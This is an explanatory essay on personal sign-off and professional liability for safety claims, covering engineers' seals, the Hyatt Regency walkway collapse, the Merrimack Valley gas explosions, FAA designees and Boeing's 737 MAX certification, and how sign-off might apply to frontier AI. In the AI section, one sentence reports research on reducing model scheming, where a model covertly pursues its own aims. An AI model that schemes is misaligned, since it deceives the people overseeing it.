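# Personal sign-off and professional liability for experts who endorse safety claims

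## What a personal sign-off says and what it exposes the signatory to

A personal sign-off is a named person's recorded endorsement of a safety claim, which others are then entitled to act on. Engineers sign for bridges, aircraft parts and railway changes, and often nobody may build, fly or operate these until an engineer has signed. If the endorsement was wrong, the signatory may lose a licence, money or, rarely, their liberty. Professional liability is the legal term for the part of this risk that concerns bad professional work.

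Interest in personal sign-off has recently spread to artificial intelligence. The companies that build the most capable AI systems publish arguments that those systems are safe enough to release, and people have begun to disagree about who should vouch for those arguments. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls for a named person to be attached to every consequential decision these companies make. Whether that would help depends on what a person commits to by being named.

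### Claims and safety cases

A safety claim is a statement that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use under stated conditions. "This footbridge is safe" is too vague to check, but "This footbridge is acceptably safe for a full crowd of pedestrians, provided someone inspects the joints every two years" is specific enough for a checker to challenge and shows the limits of the endorsement.

The argument behind such a claim is a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) defines it as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for safety in a given application and environment. The ministry distinguishes the case, which brings together all of a project's safety information, from the report that summarises it. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan,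 2026), the method formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965. Car makers, hospitals and the owners of high-rise buildings have since adopted it.

A typical safety case starts from one broad claim and divides it by hazard, or potential source of harm. Each hazard has an argument that the designers have removed it or made it unlikely enough, and each argument has supporting evidence. Feakins and colleagues insist on the argument because a test result doesn't support a claim until somebody explains why it is relevant. For a footbridge, the claim might be that the deck will carry a full crowd. The argument would be that an accepted method of calculation gives a comfortable margin and that a second team got the same answer. The evidence would be both sets of calculations and the steel's test certificates. Engineers are supposed to start the case early in the design and keep it up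 to date until the structure is taken down.

A safety case with nobody's name on it can be perfectly sound, but it commits nobody. The sign-off adds the commitment.

### The author, the signatory and the approver

National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025), since replaced by a later edition, set rules for bridges and other structures on and around Britain's trunk roads. It separated design, checking and approval. A design team did the analysis, and a check team had to examine the design using its own analytical models. The two teams could compare results but not exchange calculation sheets. Structures were categorised by complexity, cost and the consequences of failure, and those in the highest category had to be checked by a separate organisation. A technical approval authority agreed the basis of the design at the outset and later decided whether to accept the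 signed certificates.

Only the authority gave permission. Building could not start until it had accepted the design certificates, and the public could not walk across until it had accepted a further certificate confirming that the contractor had built what the designers drew. Yet the authority relied on the people who signed and did not redo the engineering. It did not review calculations when it agreed the basis of the design, even if the designer sent some in, and its acceptance did not relieve the designer or the checker of any of their responsibilities.

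Those people need not have written the analysis. National Highways wanted two signatures from each organisation. One came from the team leader, a chartered engineer or the equivalent. The other came from a "principal", a senior representative with authority to sign for the firm, and the notes to Bristol City Council's *Design and Check Certificate*, a form that follows the same rulebook, explain that this is usually someone at director level or above. A director has to be competent in the field but may never have run a calculation on this particular bridge. (In the United States, a licensed engineer's personal seal on the drawings serves a similar purpose.)

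### Four things a signatory can assert

Up to five people sign Bristol's form, and what they assert varies. A signatory can assert a fact, compliance with a rule, a professional opinion, or acceptance of the remaining risk.

An example of a statement of fact is "on 3 March we loaded the deck with twelve tonnes of water and it sagged 11 millimetres". An inspector with the site records can check whether this happened. Signatories of the Bristol form make another statement of fact when they list the construction drawings by number and certify that they have checked every one. An honest person can still get a fact wrong, but there is little room to argue afterwards about what they meant.

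Compliance is nearly as easy to check. A statement that the design follows the agreed standards can be checked against a list of documents, and most of their clauses are definite. But a bridge can satisfy every clause and still sway alarmingly if the people who drafted the standards never thought about crowds walking in step. Under National Highways' procedure, when a design broke with a standard or no standard covered the point, the designer applied for a "departure" and gave reasons, and somebody then had to use judgment.

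A professional opinion is that judgment put into words, such as "I consider this bridge adequately safe for a full crowd." No single measurement can settle whether the bridge is adequately safe. Some legislatures specify that a professional's certificate is only an opinion. The Arizona Legislature's *Certify; certification* defines a registered professional's use of the word "certify" as an expression of professional opinion, not a warranty or guarantee. A warranty would be a promise that the bridge will stand, regardless of how careful the engineer had been.

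A statement of opinion can still expose the speaker to liability, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy services company, had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. After the federal government sued it over alleged kickbacks, pension funds that had bought its shares argued that the statement was false. The Court held that an opinion does not become a false statement of fact merely because it proves mistaken, since a phrase like "I think the coffee is hot" admits the possibility of error. But speakers are exposed if they did not hold the opinion, if they included a false fact in it, or if they left out something important about how they reached it. The omission matters because a reasonable reader may take an opinion to imply a proper inquiry. An engineer who writes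 "I consider the bridge safe" without having looked at the calculations would be exposed on that last ground.

The court was interpreting a securities statute, so its ruling does not govern engineers' certificates. But its reasoning rests largely on what ordinary people understand by "I believe", and that applies well enough to certificates too.

Bristol's form avoids the problem in a different way, by having the designers and checkers certify their own conduct. They certify that they used "reasonable professional skill and care" with a view to meeting the agreed design basis and standards. The outside reviewer comes closest to giving an opinion, by finding the submission acceptable subject to comments, but nobody who signs the form certifies that the bridge is safe.

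Accepting the remaining risk is a different sort of act. An over-height lorry might one day hit the deck, but raising the deck by another metre would mean longer ramps and more money, so someone has to decide to live with that risk. Safety engineers call this person the risk owner or duty holder. Under British practice, they can stop once further reduction would cost grossly more than it gained, a test known as "as low as reasonably practicable". The decision cannot be true or false, though a critic can say that it was unreasonable or that the wrong person made it. An engineer can estimate how often lorries hit bridges, but has no special standing to say how many such accidents a town should tolerate. Feakins and colleagues would give users and regulators a part in deciding how much risk to tolerate.

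Disputes arise when one signature seems to cover several of these claims at once. If a bridge collapses, the director who signed will say they confirmed only that a procedure was followed, and the lawyer for the injured will say the director vouched for the bridge itself.

### Having to explain and having to pay

Signing exposes a person to answerability and liability. Answerability is the duty to explain and justify the endorsement later to a regulator, an employer or an inquiry. Liability means bearing a sanction, such as damages, a fine, the loss of a licence or prison. Rosenbacke and colleagues take a similar distinction from theories of public accountability. In their view, a record with a name on it provides only answerability, and if the record can change nothing, "the name is decoration". The consequences they have in mind include correcting the decision or reforming the institution,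 as well as punishment. They also do not want one person to be held responsible for the failure of a whole organisation.

An expert may have to explain a sign-off without having to pay for it, or the reverse. A witness before a public inquiry may have to give a full explanation without paying anything, and an insurer may settle a claim before the engineer has explained anything.

A second distinction is whether signatories answer for how a decision turned out (outcome accountability) or for how they made it (process accountability), including what evidence they looked at, which doubts they disclosed and whether they replied to warnings. Rosenbacke and colleagues favour judging the process. A signatory could then use the record to defend a reasonable decision that had a bad result, but could not defend ignoring a warning without a written reason. They argue that judging only by results leads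 surgeons to keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients.

Outcomes are also a poor guide where failures are rare. A bridge with a constant one per cent chance of collapsing each year would be very unsafe, yet its chance of standing for thirty years is 0.99 to the power of thirty, or about 74 per cent. Judged only by results, roughly three in four engineers who each signed for one such bridge would finish a thirty-year career with a clean record.

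Process accountability can also fail, because people can learn to produce the record without doing the thinking. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", meaning a safety case that exists to rubber-stamp a decision somebody has already made.

### Negligence and strict liability

Negligence, the usual ground for suing a professional over careless work, mixes the two kinds of accountability. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) sets out what a claimant ordinarily has to prove under American law, which is broadly similar to English law on this point. Applied to the footbridge, the test has four steps.

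The claimant must first show that the engineer owed them a duty. Drivers owe other road users reasonable care. Doctors owe their patients a higher level of care, with the prudence that prevails in the medical community, and courts judge engineers against their own profession in much the same way. This measure is called the standard of care, and the phrase about skill and care on Bristol's certificate echoes it.

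The next element is breach, which means the engineer fell below the standard of care, for example by never checking the welds that hold up the deck. Courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

The third step is causation, which requires that the injury would not have happened without the breach. If a lorry with its crane raised would have brought down any bridge, the failure to check the welds did not cause the injury. The link must also be direct enough, which normally limits the engineer's liability to harms they could reasonably have foreseen.

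Last, the claimant must have suffered a kind of loss that the law recognises. A pedestrian's broken leg qualifies, but a café that loses customers while the bridge is shut will find it harder to claim, because courts are less willing to accept negligence claims for purely financial losses.

People can sue for damages only if they have suffered a loss, so a careless engineer whose bridge stands will owe no damages. If the bridge falls, liability depends on how the engineer did the work, and one who was careful should owe nothing. When the engineer is an employee, the employer may also be liable for what they do in the course of their work.

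Strict liability applies regardless of how careful the defendant was. Its best-known form covers defective products. Someone injured by a faulty bolt can recover from the company that sold it by proving that the bolt was defective when sold and caused the injury. Courts have justified this partly by reasoning that a business is often better able than the injured customer to bear the loss or insure against it. That reasoning fits a bolt manufacturer much better than a salaried engineer. Strict liability would also turn every opinion an individual signs into the guarantee that Arizona's statute rules out.

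### Why frontier AI rests on judgment

An AI model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models, and the few companies that build them are called frontier developers. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes how a developer first trains a model on enormous amounts of data, including much of the text on the internet, then adds to its abilities with further training. The same model can answer questions, write software and act as an agent that makes and carries out complex plans. This range alone makes a safety claim awkward, because the model's "stated use" can be almost anything.

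A signatory for such a model could vouch for facts. For instance, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that a training method cut scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. The signatory would have much less basis for vouching for compliance. Engineers in other industries derive safety requirements from established regulations and standards, but Feakins and colleagues find no equivalent yet for frontier AI. Researchers have not agreed on which hazards to count either. Some consider only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, which leaves open whether a model with faulty goals is a hazard before it can do harm on that scale.

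That leaves mostly opinion and risk acceptance. Whether "under 1 per cent" is safe enough is a matter of judgment, and so is whether the model would behave the same way outside the test. The great majority of safety-case analyses in this field are qualitative, meaning that experts reason about what a model is likely to do. Few people outside the companies can check them. Ramakrishnan writes that society is relying heavily on the developers themselves to discover the risks. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that at most of these companies an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. The footbridge's approval authority therefore has no real counterpart there.

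Making experts stake their own licence or savings on such a judgment is an obvious remedy, but it could backfire. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. That argument concerns companies, but an individual who could lose a career has at least as much reason to avoid investigating closely. It is therefore unclear whether personal risk improves the judgment or only makes it more guarded, and who would accept or refuse a job that carries that risk.

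## How a professional engineer's seal works

In the United States, engineers usually give their personal sign-off on a bridge or building with a professional engineer's seal, a stamp with their name and licence number. They put it on final drawings and reports beside a signature and date. Each state has its own law and licensing board, but engineers go through much the same steps in every state.

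### From licence to seal

An engineer first needs a state licence as a professional engineer, or PE. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport and pipeline accidents, summarises the requirements in *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019). They are an accredited four-year degree, four years of experience under a licensed engineer, and passes in two examinations, one on fundamentals and one on professional practice. A licence from one state gives no right to practise in another.

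A professional engineer may seal only work that they were in responsible charge of. Alabama's legislature defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision", according to the American Bar Association's *50-State Survey of Licensed Design Professional's Stamping and Sealing Obligations* (2018). Unlicensed staff can do much of the work, as long as the engineer directs them and makes or approves the technical decisions.

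Alabama's board has turned this into four conditions based on a national model. The client must have asked the engineer, or the engineer's firm, for the documents. The engineer must have supervised their preparation and had some input before they were complete. The engineer must have reviewed the final version. Finally, the engineer must have had, and used, the authority to make any necessary changes. An engineer whose manager can veto a correction fails that last condition and should withhold the seal.

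An Alabama engineer who signs beside the seal certifies that they are "competent in the subject matter" and "responsible for the work product". The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) tells members in *What a PE Says with their Signature and Stamp* (2023) that they are also vouching that the work meets the standard of care and that the design "can be considered safe". So a seal combines a statement of fact (I controlled this work) with a professional opinion (it is good enough). Engineers can limit what a seal covers by noting which part of a drawing they are responsible for, and they mark drafts "preliminary, not for construction".

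The engineer has to seal the final documents before giving them to the client or to a public agency, such as the building department that issues permits. The department then has the engineer's name on file if anything goes wrong.

The last step is discipline, which most engineers never face. A state board can suspend or revoke a licence, separately from any damages or criminal charge. In Missouri, the board must prove its complaint to an independent commission before it can choose a penalty, which the engineer can challenge in court. An employer will usually pay for the lawyer. But as the engineer Kevin O'Beirne points out in *Responsible Charge an Essential Concept for Design Professionals* (2024), it cannot protect an employee from the board.

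### How much control is enough

States disagree about how closely an engineer must be involved in the work they seal. Since 2016, Virginia has required professionals to make or approve every decision that could affect public safety before anyone acts on it. They must also examine their staff's work during and after its preparation, and be able to show how they did so. Maryland has been more relaxed, at least for architects. In 1997 one of its appeals courts ruled that an architect could seal drawings after reviewing and approving them, because the statute referred to the architect who "prepared or approved" the document. O'Beirne cautions Maryland practitioners against relying on a ruling that old. NSPE holds that reviewing finished drawings never amounts to responsible charge.

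Practice can be looser than any of these rules. O'Beirne recalls an architect who claimed to be in responsible charge of all the firm's projects and to seal five to ten of them a week. A forty-hour week spent on nothing else would allow four to eight hours per project.

Sealing work that one did not control is known as plan stamping, and it is an offence even if the design is sound. The Missouri law in force at the time of the Hyatt case, described below, made it a misdemeanour for engineers to seal plans that neither they nor people under their "immediate personal supervision" had prepared. The state's board still prohibits the practice. In *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent, v. Missouri Board of Architects, Professional Engineers*, the board sought to discipline an engineer who had reviewed and modified an architect's plans before sealing them. The board objected that he had not supervised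 their preparation, though nobody called the plans substandard.

There are good reasons to punish engineers for sealing designs when they were not present for the decisions. A finished drawing shows what the designer decided, but not most of what the designer assumed or forgot. A reviewer can see the size of a beam but may not see that nobody asked about the soil. The client and the building department also take the seal as evidence that a qualified person was present when the decisions were made. If that is untrue, the engineer has certified something false, even if the building is sound. Boards can also prove an engineer's absence more easily than bad judgment. O'Beirne warns that an engineer's time sheets may become evidence.

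An engineer can legitimately take over someone else's design, but doing so takes a lot of work. Under Alabama's rules, a successor who replaces an unavailable colleague must redo all the professional services, including the calculations and building code research, and can keep only the drafting.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, and killed 114 people. The hotel had been open for about a year. The collapse became the best-known American case on an engineer's responsibility for work that bears their seal.

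The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor one. In the original design, six long steel rods ran from the roof down through both walkways, and each walkway rested on its own nuts and washers on those rods. This design required the steel fabricator, Havens Steel Company, to cut a screw thread along much of each rod to get the upper nuts into place. According to the Online Ethics Center's *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse*, a teaching case for engineering students, Havens asked to use two sets of shorter rods to avoid this. One set would hang the fourth-floor walkway from the roof, and the other would hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one.

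The change doubled the load on the connections under the fourth-floor walkway, though it looks harmless on paper. When two people hang from one rope, each person's hands hold one body. If the lower person lets go and grabs the upper one's ankles, the upper person's hands have to hold two bodies, while the total load on the rope stays the same. The rods from the hotel roof likewise carried the same total load as before.

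The federal National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) calculated the loads in kips (thousands of pounds). The design load is the weight of the walkway plus the weight of the crowd that the building code required engineers to assume. The code's steel rules also required a safety factor of at least 1.67, so a connection should have held at least 1.67 times its design load before failing.

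| Each fourth-floor connection | Original design | As built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 20.3 kips | 40.7 kips |
| Strength expected under the code (load × 1.67) | 33.9 kips | 68 kips |
| Estimated actual strength | 20.5 kips | 18.6 kips |
| Actual strength as a share of expected | about 60% | about 27% |

The original design therefore already fell well short of the code, and the change made the shortfall far worse. At the most heavily loaded connection, the walkways' own weight came to 18.9 kips, slightly more than the average connection could hold. The people on them added at most 2.5 kips. The Bureau estimated that no more than about 63 people were on the two walkways, a modest crowd for a hotel party. It also found that the original design could still have carried the load that night.

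### Who sealed the drawings

Jack Gillum, president of the structural engineering firm G.C.E. International, put his seal on the structural drawings. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, did the work under Gillum's supervision. In *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals examined what each man had done.

The trouble began with a misunderstanding about who was designing the connections. Fabricators often design simple ones, and Duncan testified that he had meant Havens to do these. But his drawings looked like a finished design and left out the loads Havens would have needed. Havens assumed the connections were already designed and prepared its fabrication plans, known as shop drawings, on that basis, so neither company did the engineering.

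G.C.E. had several chances to notice the problem. In February 1979, it received 42 shop drawings from Havens, and it approved and returned them ten days later. During that review, a technician asked Duncan about the change from one rod to two, and Duncan replied that it was "basically the same". When an architect on the project asked whether the new arrangement was sound, Duncan said it was, though he hadn't done the necessary calculations. In October, part of the lobby roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship, and the owner paid G.C.E. extra to check the design of the whole atrium. The firm reported that it had checked the suspended walkways and found them satisfactory, but it had checked only the roof steel.

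Other people could have caught the mistake too. The city had approved the original plans, and the contractor and the architect had both put their review stamps on the shop drawings. Each may well have felt reassured by the others' stamps.

### Why the engineers could not blame the fabricator

Missouri's board filed a complaint in 1984. After 27 days of hearings, the commission found both engineers guilty of gross negligence, which it defined as "conscious indifference to a professional duty". The board revoked their licences and the firm's certificate, and the engineers appealed.

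Their main defence was that structural engineers customarily relied on fabricators to design connections, so the fault lay with Havens. Gillum testified that he had no authority over the fabricator's employees and so could not accept responsibility for what they drew. This argument has some merit, because responsible charge is supposed to match responsibility to control.

The court rejected it. Under Missouri's statute at the time, an engineer who sealed any plans for a project became responsible for the whole project unless he attached a sealed statement disclaiming particular documents, which Gillum had not done. His firm had also contracted to provide all the structural engineering, and the project's specifications barred any steelwork from starting until the structural engineer had approved the shop drawings. So he did have control and could have sent the drawings back. The court called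 the engineer's duty "non-delegable", meaning that he could give the work to someone else but would still be responsible for it.

The court also gave a reason that applies well beyond steel. Missouri did not require a manufacturer's employees to hold licences for work on the manufacturer's own products, and the court thought this exemption probably covered the fabricator's staff. If an engineer could pass responsibility to them, the board would have no power to discipline the people responsible.

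The engineers also pointed out that one of the faults, the use of ordinary steel for the rods, had not caused the collapse. The court replied that this was not a negligence suit, in which a claimant has to prove causation and loss. The engineers had breached their duty by the time their design went into the building, and the board could have disciplined them even if the walkways had never fallen. In principle this is process accountability, though it is hard to see who would have examined the connections if they had not failed.

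Gillum's case was harsher because the court upheld discipline against him for the conduct of Duncan, his subordinate, as well as for his own failure to make sure that anyone had reviewed the drawings. The court struck out only the finding about the atrium review, because the board had never charged him with it.

Both men also lost their licences in Texas, but the Online Ethics Center records that they later practised in other states. Missouri has since softened the rule. According to vLex's *Section 7 Regulations Relating to the Practice of Professionals* (2005), a 1999 revision made engineers responsible for the contents of the documents they seal. The current text, in FindLaw's *§ 327.411. Personal seal, how used*, allows them to disclaim responsibility for other documents but does not require them to. A Missouri engineer in Gillum's position today would have a somewhat better argument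 about another company's drawings, but not about drawings that his own firm had approved.

### The industrial exemption

The manufacturing exception that the court mentioned is one form of the industrial exemption. Because of it, most manufactured products, from toasters to cars, are sold without an engineer's seal. Someone hurt by a faulty product can still sue the manufacturer, but usually no individual has put a licence at risk by approving the design. NSPE counts 53 states and territories with some kind of licensing exemption and has campaigned against these exemptions for years. Software has stayed almost entirely outside the licensing system, and an attempt to license software engineers largely failed.

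After a disaster in Massachusetts, the NTSB found that 34 states extended the exemption to public utilities.

On 13 September 2018, contractors for Columbia Gas of Massachusetts were replacing an old cast-iron gas main in the Merrimack Valley with a plastic one. Valves called regulators fed gas from a high-pressure network into the low-pressure pipes that served homes. The regulators measured the pressure through small pipes, called sensing lines, which were still attached to the old main. When the workers cut that main off, its pressure fell, so the regulators opened fully. High-pressure gas rushed into the homes. The fires and explosions killed one person, sent 22 to hospital and damaged 131 buildings.

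The workers had followed their instructions, which omitted the step of moving the sensing lines. The engineer who signed the plans had a degree and a trainee's certificate but not enough experience to sit the PE examination. Massachusetts exempted utilities, so the plans did not need a professional engineer's seal.

The NTSB blamed the company's weak engineering management and thought that a thorough review by every relevant department, together with a PE's seal, would probably have caught the omission. That is plausible, but there is little evidence that the seal would have helped. Two managers with PE licences had reviewed the project and signed it off, though neither was in responsible charge. Lack of knowledge was also only part of the problem, since a construction leader knew that the sensing lines had to move and had emailed another department about it, yet signed all three reviews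 without objecting.

The best argument for a seal here is that someone in responsible charge would have had to vouch for the information behind the plans. The trainee worked largely from electronic maps that did not show the sensing lines. An engineer whose licence was at stake would have had more reason to ask what was missing. NSPE accepts that licensing every engineer would not prevent every accident.

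Massachusetts acted within two months of the NTSB's recommendation. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *An Act Further Providing for the Safety of the Commonwealth's Natural Gas Infrastructure* (2018), a PE must stamp any plans for gas work that "could pose a material risk to public safety". The gas company keeps the plans, but the law treats them as filed with a public authority, and the state's utilities regulator can audit them. The regulator also decides which work is risky enough to require a stamp, and it did not adopt its final rules until September 2021.

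Columbia's parent company, NiSource, set its own rule sooner. It had told the NTSB that sealing every routine job would cause delays, so from January 2019 it required a seal only for complex projects, such as those that change the pressure in the system. This seems sensible, because if engineers had to seal thousands of standard connections, many would probably resort to plan stamping.

### Designs made with AI tools

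Engineers now use AI to produce designs and calculations, so boards have had to decide what responsible charge means for that work. *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), issued by the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, keeps engineers who use AI fully responsible for the work and does not create a new category for it. These engineers must have the power to "review and to change, reject or approve" the work throughout its development.

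The board says this means engineers should give an AI tool only data they have verified, and keep records of what went in, what came out and how they checked it. They should not use AI on a project in which they aren't already competent. The most demanding requirement is that they be able to reproduce the output "independently from any AI program".

Engineers have long relied on software that does far more arithmetic than anyone could do by hand, but they know which equations it solves and can check the answer with a simpler calculation. If an AI tool proposes an unusual arrangement of beams for a footbridge, an engineer can check the design by calculating the forces in each beam with ordinary methods. But if the tool looks at photographs of an old bridge and predicts, without giving any calculation, that a crack will stay harmless for ten years, the engineer would need another way to reach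 that conclusion, such as inspecting the crack and applying an established formula for crack growth. Asking a second AI system to confirm the first would not satisfy the board.

The guidelines do not make clear how literally to take the word "reproducing". On a strict reading, the engineer in the footbridge example could not seal the design, because they can verify it but might never have thought of it. A more natural reading is that engineers must be able to re-create the analysis showing that a design is safe, even if they could not have come up with the design. Even on this reading, an engineer who merely looks over a finished AI design and seals it is doing much the same thing as a plan stamper. Alabama requires successor engineers to redo the engineering when they adopt a colleague's design, and it would be odd to require less of an engineer who adopts an AI's design.

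*Duncan* also suggests that blaming the software would not help. A software company's staff are no more likely to hold engineering licences than a steel fabricator's, so responsibility would again fall on people the board cannot discipline.

North Carolina's approach therefore lets engineers save time with AI but doesn't expand what they can endorse. If no engineer can reproduce an AI system's analysis, no engineer in the state can properly seal it, even if the system has an excellent record. Under an existing rule of Alabama's board, engineers asked to certify something beyond their competence or control must either limit the certificate to what they can properly vouch for or refuse to sign. For the cracked bridge, that might mean certifying the crack's present length but not the ten-year prediction, which is what the bridge's owner most wants to know.

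## How FAA designees approve aircraft designs on the regulator's behalf

Engineers who design aircraft generally don't need a state licence, because aircraft are manufactured products and fall under the industrial exemption. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, must find that a design meets its safety rules before certifying it. The FAA doesn't have the staff to make every finding itself, so it appoints designees, which it describes as private people or organisations that represent its head.

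Section 44702(d) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code lets the FAA delegate the examination, testing and inspection behind a certificate to "a qualified private person", subject to FAA supervision and the rules in Part 183 of its regulations. A designee's signature can itself be the FAA's approval of the design data, even if no FAA employee has looked at the data, whereas a building department that receives an engineer's sealed drawings still decides for itself whether to issue a permit.

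### The path of a single finding

A Designated Engineering Representative, or DER, is an individual who approves design data for the FAA. Suppose an airline wants to put a satellite antenna on the roof of its jets. The company installing it will have to cut holes in the pressurised skin and show that the altered fuselage still meets the structural rules. A DER who specialises in structures can decide whether the company has shown this.

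The FAA's *Designated Engineering Representative (DER) Handbook* (2017) describes how engineers gain the power to approve designs on the agency's behalf. Engineers apply to a local FAA office, which makes appointments in nine fields, including structures, engines and flight testing. An appointment is a privilege, so the FAA can turn down qualified applicants. Appointees with little experience of working with the agency may spend up to two years only recommending approvals. A company DER can approve data only for their employer, while a consultant DER can work for any client. On most certification projects, the DER needs the FAA's agreement before starting.

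DERs check designs against rules the FAA has chosen. Only the FAA can grant an exemption, set special conditions for an unusual design or declare an aircraft unsafe. A DER may not interpret a regulation, so if the company wanted to reinforce the holes with an unfamiliar composite, the DER would have to ask the FAA how the rules applied. The FAA might then decide to make the finding itself.

Other engineers can help with the review, but the DER takes responsibility for the result. Unlike a professional engineer who seals drawings, a DER need not have directed the design. Much of a DER's job is reviewing other people's finished work, which NSPE says can never justify a seal. This is less of a problem for a DER's signature, because nobody takes it as evidence that the DER supervised the design. But the DER must not sign before all the supporting data is available and they have understood it.

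The DER records the finding on FAA Form 8110-3, now called a *Determination of Compliance with Airworthiness Standards* (2020). The form lists every document the DER relied on and the exact regulations the design meets. The DER vouches only for compliance with those regulations, not for the whole jet or for anything the regulations don't cover.

The FAA has no official procedure for withdrawing a signed form, although a DER who discovers an error must report it. If the airline has already installed the antenna, the only formal way to correct the failure is an airworthiness directive, a mandatory order that only the FAA can issue, and only under certain legal conditions.

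A DER who has doubts can decline to approve the data and send it to the FAA with reasons. Nobody may press a DER to approve data that does not comply with the rules or that the DER has not had time to review, and the DER must report any attempt to do so. A company DER's employer must also give the DER enough time and independence to do the work.

The FAA can end an appointment much more easily than a state board can revoke a licence. A company DER loses the appointment automatically on leaving the employer that requested it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) also allows termination for poor performance, for lack of need or "for any reason the Administrator considers appropriate". In *Steenholdt v. FAA* (2003), a federal appeals court refused to second-guess the agency's decision not to renew a DER. Missouri's board, by comparison, needed 27 days of hearings before it could discipline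 the Hyatt engineers. But a DER who loses an appointment can still work as an engineer, so the loss is less serious than losing a licence.

### When the company holds the authority

The FAA can also delegate to a whole company through an Organization Designation Authorization, or ODA, a system it created in 2005. The company sets up an internal unit, and employees called unit members make the findings. Some of these companies can issue type certificates, which approve an entire aircraft design, but the FAA never delegates that power to an individual.

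The main argument for this system is practical. The FAA says in its current instructions that managing organisations is "more efficient" than managing many individuals, a statement the trade association NATA quotes in *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025). A company can also give its signatories written procedures, training and internal audits, which a consultant working alone may lack.

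Unit members depend for pay and promotion on the company whose designs they approve. Some critics object to this, but it was equally true of company DERs. At a large manufacturer, an ODA mainly changes who chooses the signatories and whom they report to. The FAA had appointed each of Boeing's DERs, and they dealt directly with the agency's technical specialists. After Boeing received its ODA in 2009, the company selected its own unit members, who reported to managers within the unit. The FAA supervised the unit as a whole, so an engineer with a doubt had less direct contact with the regulator.

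### The pressure on Boeing's signatories

Boeing used its ODA in certifying the 737 MAX, a version of its best-selling jet with larger engines. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on one sensor at a time. False readings from that sensor caused MCAS to force down a Lion Air jet in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines jet in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to the industry news service ch-aviation.

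The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found signs of undue pressure on the unit members who worked on the MAX. It recommended that these members have open lines of communication with FAA engineers. It also found that separate groups of FAA staff had each received only fragments of information about MCAS, which made it hard for anyone to see how much the software mattered.

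The House transportation committee's final report on the MAX (2020) cites a survey that Boeing ran in 2016, in which 39 per cent of the unit members who responded perceived potential undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. It also describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Several unit members knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone at Boeing had told the FAA.

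The survey shows that many signatories did not feel free to use their own judgment, but it cannot show that the ODA was the cause, because there is no comparable survey of Boeing's DERs. The FAA also delegated more of the work as the project went on. If DERs had reviewed MCAS instead, each would still have signed only for particular documents and regulations. The strongest argument against the ODA is that a worried DER would have had an FAA specialist to call.

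### What Congress changed

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which restored part of the earlier relationship. Since January 2022, section 44741 of the U.S. Code has required the FAA to approve each newly selected unit member for design work. The company still chooses the candidate and sends evidence of their qualifications. The FAA then has 30 days to accept or reject the candidate, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the section, *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members*. The FAA must also assign advisers to unit members at companies that hold design authority, and the members may talk to the agency directly.

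The Act also penalises people who pressure a signatory. The U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* makes it unlawful for a supervisor at a manufacturer of airliners or similar large aircraft to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA. FindLaw's copy of the section defines interference as "blatant or egregious" behaviour, such as threats, that a reasonable person would see as an attempt to influence the unit member improperly. Giving the member other duties that conflict with the FAA work also counts as interference.

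This is a useful addition because most licensing laws act only on the person who signs. A rule that punished only unit members would leave them under pressure from both the FAA and their manager. But the penalty is small, with fines for an individual capped at $1,100 per violation before any adjustment for inflation (Counsel Stack, *Civil penalties*). The definition also seems to miss subtler pressure. A manager who gives a cautious engineer a slightly smaller pay rise has not made a blatant threat, and it would be hard to prove why the rise was small.

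An expert panel that the Act required similarly found in February 2024 that retaliation was still possible at Boeing, particularly through salaries and the ranking that decides whom to furlough first. The company had already reorganised its unit in a way that reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation.

Unit members can report interference, and since 2023 the FAA has had a team to review their complaints. In October 2025, the agency added these protections to its main instructions for the system, *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025). According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), 75 companies had an ODA.

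The new instructions also replaced the FAA's regular audit of these companies with year-round surveillance that concentrates on whatever the agency considers riskiest. The FAA's *Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2025) explains that a company's record and the complexity of its work determine its surveillance period, which ranges from one to four years. This could direct inspectors to the right places, but only if the FAA knows where the risks are, which it did not in the case of MCAS.

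In slides for its *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Webinar* (2025), the FAA reported that companies' performance scores had fallen in 2024 and that its inspectors had found more violations of airworthiness rules, including more significant ones. It cautioned that a new scoring scale might explain some of the fall in scores, but the new scale wouldn't obviously explain the extra violations.

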